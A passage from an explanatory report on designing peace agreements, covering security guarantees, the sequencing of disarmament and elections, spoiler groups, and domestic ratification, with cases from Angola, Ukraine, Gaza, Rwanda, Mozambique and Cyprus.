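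The equality studies described earlier seem to suggest the opposite. Albin and Druckman found that durable agreements were associated with equal shares of things like political power, but not with equal military measures. The two groups of researchers measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A clause that makes both sides disarm at the same rate counts as military equality but leaves neither with an army, while one that gives a minority its own regional force counts as military power-sharing but may be far from equal. A party that fears attack probably cares more about what it keeps than about whether the other side gives up the same amount.

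More recent work complicates Walter's view that demands to disarm mainly frighten people. Kane also reports findings by Aila Matanock (2017) and Eric Keels (2018) that peace lasted longer after agreements that included programmes to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life. Matanock found no such effect for wider reforms of the security forces. The programmes may make it harder to restart a war, or the parties who accept them may already feel safe. The order of disarmament and elections also matters, as a later section explains.

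Like the research on equal terms, these studies cover only signed agreements, and they can't prove that the terms themselves made peace last.

### What a mediator can write into the terms

Provisions for monitoring and protection are as much a part of a settlement proposal as the division of territory or revenue. A mediator who leaves them for later as technical details may produce terms that are generous on every issue but still too dangerous to accept. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibos, who were fighting for a separate state, an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. According to Walter, the offer did little to reduce the Ibos' fear of persecution after the war, and without an outside guarantor it failed to produce a settlement.

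Some terms make cheating less dangerous even if nobody enforces them. In Rhodesia, the agreement put many of the guerrillas' assembly points near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so they could escape if the army attacked. White Rhodesians could keep dual citizenship with Britain, which gave them an escape route too. In Nicaragua, the Contra rebels could gather in five security zones, and the government had to keep its forces at least 20 kilometres away from them.

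Terms that depend on an outsider are only as credible as the outsider's willingness to act. Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs an interest of its own in keeping the promise, enough force to punish either side, and a visible way to show its resolve, such as troops already in place. A clause that requires 5,000 peacekeepers is useless if no government will send them. Before putting a proposal to the parties, a mediator, human or machine, therefore has to ask possible guarantors how many troops they would send, what those troops could do and how long they would stay. The proposal can also specify that neither side has to disarm until the troops arrive.

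If only a weak guarantor is available, the other terms have to provide more of the protection. The 1972 peace between Sudan's government and southern rebels lasted eleven years. Its outside guarantee was little more than a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, that returning rebels would not suffer reprisals. But the agreement also gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners.

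## Sequencing: the order in which terms are agreed and carried out

Sequencing refers to both the order in which parties discuss and agree on issues (the order of negotiation) and the order in which they carry out their promises (the order of implementation). The two can differ a great deal, since parties can agree on everything at once and then carry it out over ten years.

### The order of negotiation

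Negotiators often start with the easier issues, hoping that early agreements will build trust. In the Oslo accord of 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on limited Palestinian self-rule and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later talks, which never settled them. Starting with the easier issues can hide for years that no full deal exists. Some delay may be unavoidable, though. International IDEA's *Sequencing peace agreements and constitutions in the political settlement process* advises that a country often needs to write its constitution in stages if the parties have to build trust first. South Africa did this, with an interim constitution in 1993 and a final one in 1996.

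Other negotiators start with the hardest issue. In 2005 the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated between Indonesia's government and rebels who wanted independence for the province of Aceh. He pressed the rebels from the start to consider autonomy instead. They dropped the demand for independence in February, and the two sides signed a full agreement in August. If the rebels had refused, the talks would probably have ended.

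A third approach is the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, which Colombia's government and the FARC adopted. It lets a party offer a concession provisionally and take it back if it dislikes the rest of the deal. It also makes trades between issues possible, such as territory for revenue in the four-issue example. If A and B settled each issue separately by splitting it in half, A would refuse the result. But one unresolved issue holds up all the others, and people keep dying in the meantime.

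The parties also have to decide when to stop fighting. In El Salvador, the FMLN guerrillas refused a ceasefire until they had most of the political terms they wanted, because fighting was their main leverage. The chapter on El Salvador that the mediator Alvaro de Soto co-wrote for Clayton, Mason and colleagues' *Ceasefires* (2025) calls the ceasefire "the ultimate bargaining chip". Still, the two sides agreed on human rights in July 1990, and United Nations monitors began checking compliance in 1991, while the war continued.

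### Why a different order is a different offer

None of the scoring methods described earlier accounts for timing, even though each step in carrying out a deal changes what the parties could get by going back to war.

Suppose the equal deal, worth 61.8 points to each side, requires A to withdraw its troops and B to disarm. At the start, fighting is worth 60 points to A and 40 to B. If B disarms completely, fighting becomes worth 20 points more to A and 30 less to B. If A withdraws completely, fighting becomes worth 20 points less to A and 30 more to B. A side breaks the deal as soon as fighting is worth more than 61.8 points to it.

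| First step | Fighting is worth to A | Fighting is worth to B | Who breaks the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B disarms completely | 80 | 10 | A |
| B disarms by half | 70 | 25 | A |
| A withdraws completely | 40 | 70 | B |
| A withdraws by half | 50 | 55 | Nobody |

If A completes half its withdrawal and B then completes half its disarmament, the figures return to 60 and 40, and the two sides can repeat the exchange to complete the deal. Two rounds are enough if A goes first, but they need at least twelve if B does, because A gains only 1.8 points from the deal and even a small step by B would tempt A to attack. A mediator therefore has a reason to ask the side that gains least to move first, since the other side has more to lose by cheating. But that side is often the stronger one, which can most easily refuse.

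The example assumes that the two sides' losses cancel out, which Walter doubted. It also leaves out stalling, where a side keeps what it has received and delays its own next step.

### Angola, 1991 to 1992

In May 1991 Angola's government and UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords to end their civil war. The accords provided for a ceasefire, a joint army of 50,000 and elections in the autumn of 1992. Both sides were supposed to gather their soldiers in camps and demobilise those the new army didn't need. The United Nations sent only about 350 unarmed military observers.

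Demobilisation was far behind schedule, but the elections went ahead on 29 and 30 September 1992. The two sides had formally established the joint army only days earlier, and UNITA still had most of its own forces. President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6 per cent of the vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40.1 per cent. Neither won a majority, so a second round was required. Savimbi alleged fraud and withdrew his generals from the joint army. By the end of October, Angola was at war again.

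The vote could give one side the presidency while the other still had an army to fight for it. But putting demobilisation first would have shifted the risk to UNITA, which would have had to disarm before knowing whether it would have any share of power. UNITA was already complaining that the government was moving soldiers into a new paramilitary police force. The agreement would probably also have had to promise the loser of the election something to make the safer order acceptable.

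In Mozambique, the 1992 peace accord also called for elections within a year, but the vote took place only in October 1994, after the two armies had largely demobilised. The peace lasted about two decades. But Mozambique differed from Angola in other ways too. The United Nations sent more than 6,000 troops there, and the rebels, unlike UNITA, had no diamond fields to pay for another war.

### Minsk, 2014 to 2015

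In eastern Ukraine, the parties signed an agreement that set the order of steps, then disagreed about whether to follow it. The first Minsk agreement, of September 2014, called for early local elections in the areas that Russian-backed separatists held and for international monitoring of the border with Russia, but didn't say which should come first. Under the second, of February 2015, Ukraine would begin to regain control of the border the day after the local elections, and would have full control only after a political settlement that included autonomy for the separatist areas.

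Ukraine accepted this order while its troops were close to encirclement at the town of Debaltseve. It later argued that a vote couldn't be free while armed groups ran the area and Russia could send in soldiers and weapons. It asked for security and control of the border first, but Russia insisted on the written order. In December 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that if Ukraine got control of the border first, there could be a massacre like the one at Srebrenica in Bosnia.

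Both sequences included the same terms on elections, autonomy and control of the border. If the elections came first, the Russian-backed separatists could win office while their own forces held the territory, and keep their supply line across the border. If control of the border was handed over first, the separatists would lose their protection before they had any autonomy.

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, proposed a compromise in which autonomy would begin provisionally on election day and become permanent if international observers judged the vote fair. Ukraine accepted the formula in October 2019 despite protests in Kyiv, but the formula didn't settle who would control the border on election day. The local elections never took place, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

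The real obstacle may have been autonomy rather than the order of steps. Many Ukrainians believed that Russia wanted to use the autonomous areas as a permanent veto over Ukraine's foreign policy. If they were right, the two sides wanted opposite things from autonomy, and no timetable could have saved the agreement.

### The Gaza plan

The Trump administration published a 20-point plan to end the war in Gaza in late September 2025. According to Xinhua's *What to know about Gaza disarmament pact* (2026), Israel and Hamas agreed in early October to the plan's first phase, which included a ceasefire, a partial Israeli withdrawal, aid and an exchange of captives. Hamas freed the 20 living hostages within days, and Israel released nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees. Each side could see at once whether the other had delivered. But the exchange used up most of Hamas's leverage, leaving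 its weapons as the main thing it could still trade.

The second phase, which began in January 2026, covers disarmament, a new Palestinian administration and reconstruction. On 30 July President Trump announced that Hamas had accepted a 15-point roadmap for it. According to Arab News' *Trump's Gaza plan hinges on Hamas disarmament, Israeli withdrawals* (2026), the roadmap called for Hamas to give up its arms as Israel withdrew. Israel rejected this and said it would not pull back until Hamas had disarmed completely. Xinhua reported that Trump also said the withdrawal would follow disarmament. Ben Ari (2026), in *Behind Trump's optimism*, described a deadlock in which disarmament and withdrawal each depended on the other.

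An international force could break the deadlock by protecting each side while the other moved. Egyptian state television reported that Hamas would start listing its weapons when the force and the new Palestinian committee entered Gaza. Under American pressure, Israel approved a limited pilot deployment in late November. Hamas replied that it still supported the disarmament plan but that Israel was violating the ceasefire (DeCamp, 2026, *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*).

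As of 3 December 2026, the pilot force had not yet entered Gaza. Cornwell (2026), in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*, reported that up to 500 personnel would go to Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli military control. Israel says the force's only job is to disarm Hamas, but its United Nations mandate also includes securing the borders, protecting aid and training a Palestinian police force. A force limited to the job Israel describes would not protect Hamas while it disarmed first.

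### How much of an agreement the parties carry out

The Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame, tracks 51 types of provision in comprehensive peace agreements for up to ten years after signing. A 2015 study of the data, which Kane summarises, found that the parties fully carried out half of the provisions in agreements from 1989 to 2012 and barely or never started 28 per cent.

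| How often the parties carried it out | Provisions |
|---|---|
| More often | Ceasefires, international verification, political and electoral reform, prisoner releases, amnesties |
| In between | Transitional power-sharing governments, disarmament and demobilisation |
| Less often | Territorial and economic power-sharing, police and military reform, judicial reform, the return of refugees |

Territorial power-sharing, one of the provisions that best predicted lasting peace in the studies described earlier, is among those whose implementation lags. A government gives up little by granting an amnesty and can do it with one decision, whereas handing a region to former enemies takes years and is hard to reverse. Verification and transitional governments usually come in the first few years, while implementation of truth commissions and natural resource sharing peaks after eight to ten years.

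Joshi and Quinn (2015) found in *Implementing the Peace* that the more of a comprehensive agreement the parties carry out, the longer peace lasts. This also held for peace between the government and armed groups that hadn't signed.

*Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026) uses a newer dataset that followed 34 comprehensive agreements for 15 years. In 16 of them, the parties carried out roughly four-fifths or more of the terms, and 11 of these 16 (69 per cent) had no year of renewed armed conflict. Of the other 18, only 6 (33 per cent) avoided renewed conflict throughout. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. As with Högbladh's figures, the causation can also run the other way.

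High implementation was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for peace. Nepal and Guatemala stayed at peace although the parties fell short of the four-fifths mark, and fighting resumed in Sierra Leone even though its 1999 agreement passed that mark. Kumek and colleagues found five combinations of conditions that usually went with lasting peace. Two of these included high implementation, along with power-sharing and either broad reforms or strong international assistance.

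### Early elections

Researchers have studied the timing of elections more than that of any other step. *Time to Kill* (Brancati and Snyder, 2011) examined all elections after civil wars from 1945 to 2008, comparing otherwise similar countries, and found that early elections substantially raised the risk of another war. Demobilisation, peacekeeping, power-sharing and strong institutions reduced that risk. George Mason University's *Elections are good, right* reports that Thomas Flores and Irfan Nooruddin found the risk was greatest in new democracies that voted within two years of a war's end.

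The steps taken before an election seem to matter more than its date. In *Sequencing the Peace*, Joshi, Melander and Quinn (2017) studied whether the parties to comprehensive agreements had formed a transitional power-sharing government, released prisoners and granted amnesties before the first election. Elections that followed such measures could help keep the peace, while elections without them were much more likely to end in renewed war. Two other studies that Kane reviews support this view. Among 49 agreements, promising elections alone made no difference, but peace lasted longer when the terms clearly allowed all sides to run candidates. Changing the electoral laws before the first vote also reduced the risk of renewed war.

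Postponing elections also has risks. George Willcoxon, a political scientist at the United Nations, found in *Why do countries relapse into war* that the likelihood of relapse rose by 6 per cent for every year of delay. Countries that had held a national election in the past five years had a 56 per cent lower risk. Part of this may be because safer countries find it easier to hold elections. But both findings could be true if an election is dangerous while two armies are still intact, and a government that never holds one becomes dangerous later.

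Outside help can make an early vote safer. *How United Nations peace operations can help overcome perils to post-conflict elections* (Arı, Gizelis and Maekawa, 2025) analysed 628 elections in 80 countries that had been through civil wars. Elections were of higher quality where the United Nations had a mission, especially in countries with little experience of competitive voting. The study did not measure whether war returned.

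### Gradual steps or a full package

A gradual process lets each side test the other before it risks much. But it also gives opponents time to organise, including those who time their attacks to stop the next step. Governments change in the meantime, and the parties may lose interest once the worst of the fighting is over. Power-sharing tends to happen early or not at all. One study that Kane cites found that up to 60 per cent of the political, economic and territorial power-sharing that took place happened in the first year.

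A full package makes it harder for a side to collect its gains and walk away, because each promise depends on the others. In a second study, of 196 agreements, Joshi and Quinn found that peace lasted longer when an agreement covered more policy areas. But parties that can agree on so much may have been closer to peace from the start. Narrower agreements are also useful, since signing one predicts that later mediation will succeed. Colombia's negotiators kept to the topics they thought strictly necessary to end the war.

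Parties can negotiate a full package and still carry it out gradually, as they did in Aceh. Between September and December 2005, the rebels handed over 840 weapons in four stages, and Indonesia withdrew troops at each stage. Monitors from the European Union and South-East Asian countries counted the weapons and the departing troops. Local elections came a year later, after the rebels had disarmed. Kumek and colleagues record no year of renewed armed conflict in the 15 years after the agreement.

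The Aceh timetable would be much harder to copy in Gaza or eastern Ukraine. Indonesia could keep 14,700 soldiers in Aceh, so withdrawing the rest did little to weaken it, and the rebels had dropped their demand for independence before they disarmed.

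## Spoilers: those who gain from wrecking an agreement

Even if the main parties want a deal and trust each other enough to sign it, others may be better off if the war continues. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) defines these spoilers as leaders and parties who see the coming peace as a threat to their power, interests or beliefs, and who use violence to stop it. By this definition, a war has no spoilers until at least two of the warring parties have publicly committed to peace.

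An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to keep its promises. It usually cheats in secret, because it wants the peace process to continue as long as the process strengthens it. An outside spoiler either refused to join the agreement or was kept out by the other parties. Outside spoilers tend to attack openly, for instance by assassinating moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks.

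### Matching the response to the spoiler's aims

Stedman classifies spoilers mainly by what they want, and recommends a different response to each type.

| Type | What it wants | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Particular things, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Inducement: meet its demands, if the other parties can accept them |
| Greedy | More or less, depending on the cost and risk of getting it | Socialisation: set rules of behaviour, with rewards for keeping them and penalties for breaking them |
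| Total | All the power, whatever the cost | Coercion: defeat it, or go ahead without it and protect everyone else |

In Cambodia, for example, the United Nations went ahead with the 1993 election without the Khmer Rouge, who had refused to disarm, and redeployed its peacekeepers to protect the vote. Stedman compares this to a train that leaves on time whether or not everyone is on board. Threatening to withdraw the peacekeepers is another form of coercion, but it works only on a spoiler that wants them to stay.

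A concession can have opposite effects on different types of spoiler. Suppose a rebel faction attacks a peace process and demands ten command posts in the new army. If its aims are limited, getting the posts may lead it to prefer peace to war. If it wants total power, it will accept the posts but use them to prepare its next attack, and it will have learned that violence wins concessions.

A mediator can be right about a spoiler's probable type and still make a bad decision. Suppose a concession would save 10,000 lives if the spoiler's aims are limited, but lead to 50,000 more deaths if its aims are total. A mediator who is 80 per cent sure that the aims are limited should still refuse, because the expected gain is 8,000 lives and the expected loss is 10,000.

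American officials faced this kind of choice in Angola in 1992, when the UNITA leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the election result and went back to war. Diplomats in Luanda believed he wanted complete power and urged Washington to give him an ultimatum. Their superiors, some of whom had worked with Savimbi for years, thought he only wanted a better deal and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him. Savimbi kept fighting. He returned to negotiations a year later, after the government had won back territory and the United Nations had imposed sanctions on UNITA. By then about 300,000 people had died. Stedman classes UNITA as at least a greedy spoiler and argues that offers without a credible threat only encouraged it.

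### Renamo in Mozambique

Renamo, a Mozambican rebel movement that South Africa had trained and supplied, was so brutal to civilians that it became known as the Khmer Rouge of Africa. It made peace with the government in October 1992 but later boycotted the peace process for three months.

The United Nations representative, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million fund from Italy to help Renamo become a political party, and he could tie the money to Renamo's compliance. He could also offer recognition. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, wanted people to see him as a nationalist who had fought for democracy, not as a South African puppet. Leaders of neighbouring countries met him despite their distaste.

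Dhlakama responded to these rewards by asking for more, and Ajello granted several demands that went beyond the peace accord. In October 1993 Ajello threatened to end the mission, and Renamo renewed its promises. But the threat became less believable as the election approached, because the United Nations had spent $800 million and was unlikely to leave without holding the vote.

Renamo tried to boycott the election in October 1994. Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not accept any obstruction, and the United Nations and the United States promised to investigate allegations of fraud. Renamo took part, lost, and took its seats in parliament.

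Stedman considers Renamo a limited spoiler and the case a success for inducement, although the cycle of demands ended only after neighbouring countries made a threat. Renamo also had few alternatives because it had no diamonds to sell and South Africa now wanted the war to end. Renamo took up arms again in 2013, still under Dhlakama, at a time when Mozambique expected large revenues from natural gas. A new peace accord followed in 2019.

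### Rwanda and the Arusha Accords

In August 1993, Rwanda's government signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of exiles from the Tutsi minority. The terms were detailed and looked balanced. President Juvénal Habyarimana's party and the RPF would each get five of the 21 ministries, with the rest going to other parties. The RPF would also get half of the army's command posts, which government hardliners resented, and supply 40 per cent of the other soldiers. This eased its fear of attack.

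The hardliners came from the Hutu majority, and Tutsi were usually estimated at only about 14 per cent of the population. The most extreme had their own party, the CDR, which had no place in the new government. The United States and France wanted to include it, but the RPF refused because the CDR preached ethnic supremacy.

On 11 January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda, sent UN headquarters a warning from an informant, who described militias training for genocide, lists of Hutu moderates to assassinate, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the United Nations would leave. Dallaire asked for permission to search for weapons independently. Headquarters told him to search only alongside the local authorities, some of whom the informant had implicated.

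Habyarimana, meanwhile, was delaying the new government. The United Nations treated him as the main obstacle, and on 5 April it warned that the peacekeepers would leave if the parties did not carry out the accords. He gave in the next day, and assassins shot down his plane that night. The Presidential Guard and the CDR killed most of the leading Hutu moderates, and the Guard killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Militias began murdering Tutsi across the country. More than 800,000 people died in less than three months, compared with about 10,000 in the three years of civil war before the accords. The United Nations responded by reducing its peacekeeping force.

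In Stedman's analysis, the United Nations recognized only one of the two spoilers in Rwanda. Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who feared his own followers, and the threat to withdraw peacekeepers worked on him. The CDR was a total spoiler that wanted the peacekeepers gone, so the same threat encouraged it.

Scholars disagree about whether the terms helped to cause the collapse. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *The Other Lesson of Rwanda* (1996) that mediators provoked a violent backlash by pushing the regime to give up so much. If he is right, a smaller share for the RPF or a place for the CDR might have given the hardliners something to lose. Stedman instead blames the lack of a plan for dealing with the people the accords excluded. The signatories had hoped that a strong United Nations force would neutralise the extremists, but the force that arrived was weaker than Dallaire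 thought necessary.

There is some evidence for each view. According to the January warning, the extremists planned to attack when the new government took office, which suggests that they were reacting to what the accords would take from them. But seats for the CDR might not have satisfied them, because the plot also involved members of the Presidential Guard and close advisers to Habyarimana, whose party already had five ministries. Events outside the talks strengthened the extremists too. In October 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi attempted a coup against the elected Hutu president, who died in the violence along with at least 50,000 other people.

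The two explanations are compatible. Terms that took so much power from a well-armed group could work only if someone could restrain it. Once it was clear that no force was coming to do so, the mediators had good reason to reconsider the terms, or at least to protect the moderates before pressing Habyarimana to carry out the agreement.

### Objections to the label and the types

A mediator who calls a group a spoiler has already decided that the agreement deserves support. GSDRC's *Peace Building and Spoilers* summarises an article arguing that a badly designed or imposed peace process can itself encourage spoiling. Stedman accepts that outsiders must take sides on which demands are legitimate, and thinks they do so too rarely.

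Stedman's account of Cambodia shows how the label "spoiler" can mislead. The Khmer Rouge complained that the United Nations had not taken control of the government's administration, and Stedman concedes that the complaint had some merit. But United Nations officials saw the Khmer Rouge as the main threat and needed the government's cooperation to hold the election. They did little when the government's police attacked and assassinated members of the opposition. After the ruling party lost the vote in May 1993, it organised riots, and some of its officials declared that one region had seceded. The party ended up with more power than its votes had earned, and in 1997 it drove its coalition partner out by force.

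In *The Perils of Profiling* (2006), Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argue that power and opportunity explain the collapse of agreements better than a spoiler's type does. In their view, a party wrecks a deal when it is strong enough to gain by doing so, and one that looks moderate may simply be weak. Stedman says he judged each spoiler's type from evidence of intentions at the time, but the American officials who disagreed about Savimbi had much of the same evidence.

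Most of Stedman's cases fit both theories. Savimbi was ambitious, but he also had diamond mines, foreign suppliers and an intact army, none of which Dhlakama could count on in 1994. A change in opportunities more easily explains why Renamo returned to fighting in 2013 under the same leader. UNITA's ceasefire, signed within six weeks of Savimbi's death in February 2002, also fits both theories, because UNITA had lost its leader and was close to military defeat. Greenhill and Major's approach is more practical for a mediator, because weapons and income are easier to observe than a leader's ultimate aims.

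*Fighting Over Peace* (Reiter, 2016) classifies spoiler violence by whether it aims to end an agreement (termination spoiling) or change it (modification spoiling). Its data cover about 300 civil war agreements from 1990 to 2011. According to a review of the book, *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018), Reiter concludes that spoiling is basically a bargaining tool, and that governments and armies use it, not just extremists.

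Most groups that try to end an agreement are too weak to succeed, and the signatories usually ignore them. Reiter finds that these groups endanger peace only if they are acting for a government that doesn't want to comply, or if the agreement left out powerful actors. Attempts to change an agreement succeed more often, particularly when strong groups make them. Such attempts typically lead to a more stable peace, because the signatories renegotiate vague terms or unrealistic deadlines. But impossible demands can be a sign that the peace is about to fail.

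Renamo's boycott fits the description of modification spoiling, and the CDR was the kind of powerful outsider that Reiter considers dangerous. His findings suggest that mediators should not treat every attack as a threat to the agreement's survival. However, a warning about powerful actors is useful only if mediators can measure a group's power before it attacks, rather than infer it from the damage afterward.

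Stedman's definition also leaves out opponents who don't use violence. Elman (2015), in *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, points out that in democracies they may use the courts, the media or other institutions instead. In the Philippines, opponents of a land agreement between the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front took it to the Supreme Court, which ruled it unconstitutional in 2008.

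### How extremist violence destroys trust

A small group can rarely defeat the signatories, but it may be able to turn them against each other. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) argue that extremist violence is strategic and exploits the moderates' uncertainty about each other. After a bombing, the victims' side has to decide whether its partner couldn't stop the attack or didn't try.

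In the four-issue example, B signs the equal deal only if it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that A will keep the terms. Suppose B puts the chance at 70 per cent, and then extremists on A's side plan a bombing. A tries to stop them if it is sincere, but if it is insincere, it does nothing and the bomb goes off.

Suppose A's police are good and stop three attacks in four when they try. If the bomb goes off anyway, B should lower its estimate that A is sincere to

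(0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1) = 37 per cent

and refuse the deal. If A's police are weak and can stop only one attack in four, B's estimate falls only to 64 per cent, and B still signs. The same bomb does more damage when A looks strong, because A then has less of an excuse. The extremists also take a risk, since a foiled attack would prove to B that A is sincere.

An outside guarantee makes sabotage harder. If a force limits B's losses when A cheats, B needs to be only 31 per cent sure that A will comply, so B would sign after either bombing.

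In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, a republican splinter group called the Real IRA killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland. The agreement survived the attack. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the main IRA, condemned the bombing, which made it easier for the other parties to believe that their partner in the agreement was not behind it.

### Outside states as spoilers

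Foreign governments can also keep an agreement from working. In *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, Ogutcu-Fu (2020) argues that states which intervene in a civil war keep influencing their wartime allies after the parties sign. If so, a mediator has to ask whether the foreign backers would tolerate the terms, even if they take no part in the talks.

Stedman's cases suggest that a spoiler's foreign backers matter a great deal. French weapons reached Rwanda in January 1994, in violation of the Arusha Accords, and UNITA received supplies through Zaire. In Cambodia, by contrast, China and Thailand had backed the Khmer Rouge but publicly supported the 1993 election, and the Khmer Rouge then did not seriously try to stop it. A backer can be a mediator's best source of pressure on a spoiler, but is often slow to admit that its ally is one.

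### What a proposal can do about spoilers

Mediators can prepare the parties for violence. Joseph Young, a researcher quoted by American University (2016), says moderates should expect attacks and try not to let them derail the talks, because an attack may not be evidence of whether the other side wants peace. This advice is sound when the attackers act independently of the other side, but the victims often can't tell whether they do.

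A joint response, agreed in advance, can help each side find out whether the other is sincere. The terms could require the attackers' side to condemn the attack, make arrests and open its investigation to monitors. In the example, suppose a sincere A is three times as likely to take these steps as an insincere one. If A takes them after the bombing, B's estimate that A is sincere rises from 37 per cent back to 64, and the deal survives. The steps have to be demanding enough that an insincere party would avoid them, so a condemnation alone is weak evidence.

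Without such a plan, the parties have to negotiate their response while people are grieving and angry. The Washington Institute's *Negotiating under Fire*, which draws on about 75 interviews with negotiators, mediators and other experts, examines what happened after the Jewish extremist Baruch Goldstein killed 29 Palestinians in a mosque in Hebron in February 1994. The Palestinians suspended their talks with Israel, and the two sides took until the end of March to agree on measures that included international observers in the city.

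The hardest decision is whom to include. Formal fairness methods such as Adjusted Winner count only the preferences of the parties in the talks, so a division can score perfectly while giving an armed group outside them a strong reason to attack. But each additional party brings demands that the others have to accept, and a total spoiler inside the government may do more harm than one outside it.

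Leaving a group out doesn't necessarily ruin a deal. *Partial Peace* (Nilsson 2008) found that signatories could keep the peace with each other even when excluded rebel groups went on fighting. Governments sometimes exclude groups on purpose, and may sign with one faction to concentrate their military effort on those that remain (Lounsbery 2023).

Taken together, Reiter's and Stedman's work suggests that a mediator should try hardest to include groups that are strong enough to wreck the agreement and whose demands the other parties can meet. If a group is strong but its demands are unacceptable, the proposal needs to protect against it. The terms can also let excluded groups join later. In Cambodia, the United Nations refused to let the Khmer Rouge hold up the election but left them free to rejoin the peace process if they accepted its rules.

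## Buy-in: from a signature to a deal people will carry out

A signature means that a few leaders accepted the terms on a particular day. Buy-in is the willingness of those leaders, their followers and the public to carry out the terms over the following years. Leaders can sign without that willingness, for instance to escape sanctions. They can also sign sincerely and then find that their commanders won't disarm, legislators won't pass the necessary laws, or voters reject the deal.

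### The two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares international negotiation to a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader faces foreign leaders at one table and, at the other, the legislators, officials, interest groups and advisers whose support the leader needs at home. A deal has to satisfy the people at both tables.

Putnam defines a side's win-set as the deals its constituents would approve. A deal can survive only if it falls within both sides' win-sets. This approval, which Putnam calls ratification, doesn't have to be a formal vote. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending and the trade unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed.

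In the four-issue example, suppose fighting on is worth 60 points to A's leaders and 40 to B's, so both would sign the equal deal of 61.8 points each. But each side must also hold a referendum, and B's voters will reject any deal that gives B less than 50 points. The most B can get depends on what A's voters demand.

| Least that A's voters accept | Most that B can get | Can both sides ratify a deal? |
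|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63.3 | Yes, including the equal deal |
| 68 | 56.7 | Yes, but not the equal deal |
| 72 | 53 | Yes, but only on terms that favour A |
| 76 | 49 | No |

Demanding voters can therefore help a negotiator. If B believes that A's voters will reject anything below 72, A's leaders can credibly refuse to accept less. But if the voters really insist on 76, there is no deal, even though both sides' leaders want one.

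Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which a leader can't get others to honour it. The equal deal required B to be at least 58 per cent sure that A would keep the terms. Suppose B is 90 per cent sure that A's president is sincere, but sees only a 60 per cent chance that a sincere president could make the army comply. The chance that A keeps the terms is then 54 per cent, so B should refuse.

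Sometimes a foreign deal helps leaders win an argument at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that a powerful faction in each government already wanted the policy but couldn't get it adopted without foreign pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a measure he privately favoured. The governments kept almost all their promises.

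### Cyprus, 2004

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after Greece's military government backed a coup on the island. The United Nations later proposed to reunite the Greek Cypriot south and the Turkish Cypriot north as a federation of two states. The proposal became known as the Annan Plan, after Secretary-General Kofi Annan.

In February 2004 the leaders of the two communities agreed that Annan could complete the text if they deadlocked, and that each community would then vote on it. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004), the Greek Cypriot negotiators produced a full list of their demands only in late March. The list ran to 44 pages, and they never ranked the demands by importance. Annan finished the plan himself just before midnight on 31 March. Neither leader signed it, so voters had to judge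 terms that their own negotiators had not agreed on.

On 24 April, 64.9 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters approved the plan, but 75.8 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. The plan needed a majority in both communities, so it never took effect. Twenty years later the island was still divided, as Cyprus Mail's *20 years since the Annan plan referendum* (2024) noted.

The two communities had different outside options. Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week after the vote, so Greek Cypriots would enjoy the benefits of membership whether or not the island reunited. The United Nations concluded that many of them saw little gain in a settlement and considerable inconvenience and risk. Turkish Cypriots needed a settlement to end their isolation. Bahcheli adds in *Saying Yes to EU Accession* that most of them were satisfied with the autonomy on offer and with Turkey's continuing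 role as a guarantor. They voted yes even though the plan would have required between a quarter and a third of them to move.

Opponents denied that the plan was fair. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* describes the No vote as a rejection of a one-sided plan and the process behind it, not of reunification. Annan had tried to balance the concessions. For example, his final version roughly doubled the property in the north that Greek Cypriots could recover, but slightly lowered the limits on how many of them could live there. The Greek Cypriot leader, Tassos Papadopoulos, disputed the United Nations report in an official letter. Annan (2004), in *Letter dated 15 June 2004 from the Secretary-General*, replied that he stood fully by the report.

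The disagreement was partly about risk. Greek Cypriots would have given up their internationally recognised state at once, while Turkey would have withdrawn troops and handed over land in stages over several years. Many Greek Cypriots did not trust Turkey to do so. AKEL, their largest party, called for a "soft No" unless it got stronger guarantees of security and implementation. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution intended to provide those guarantees, and Papadopoulos had not wanted the Council to act before the vote.

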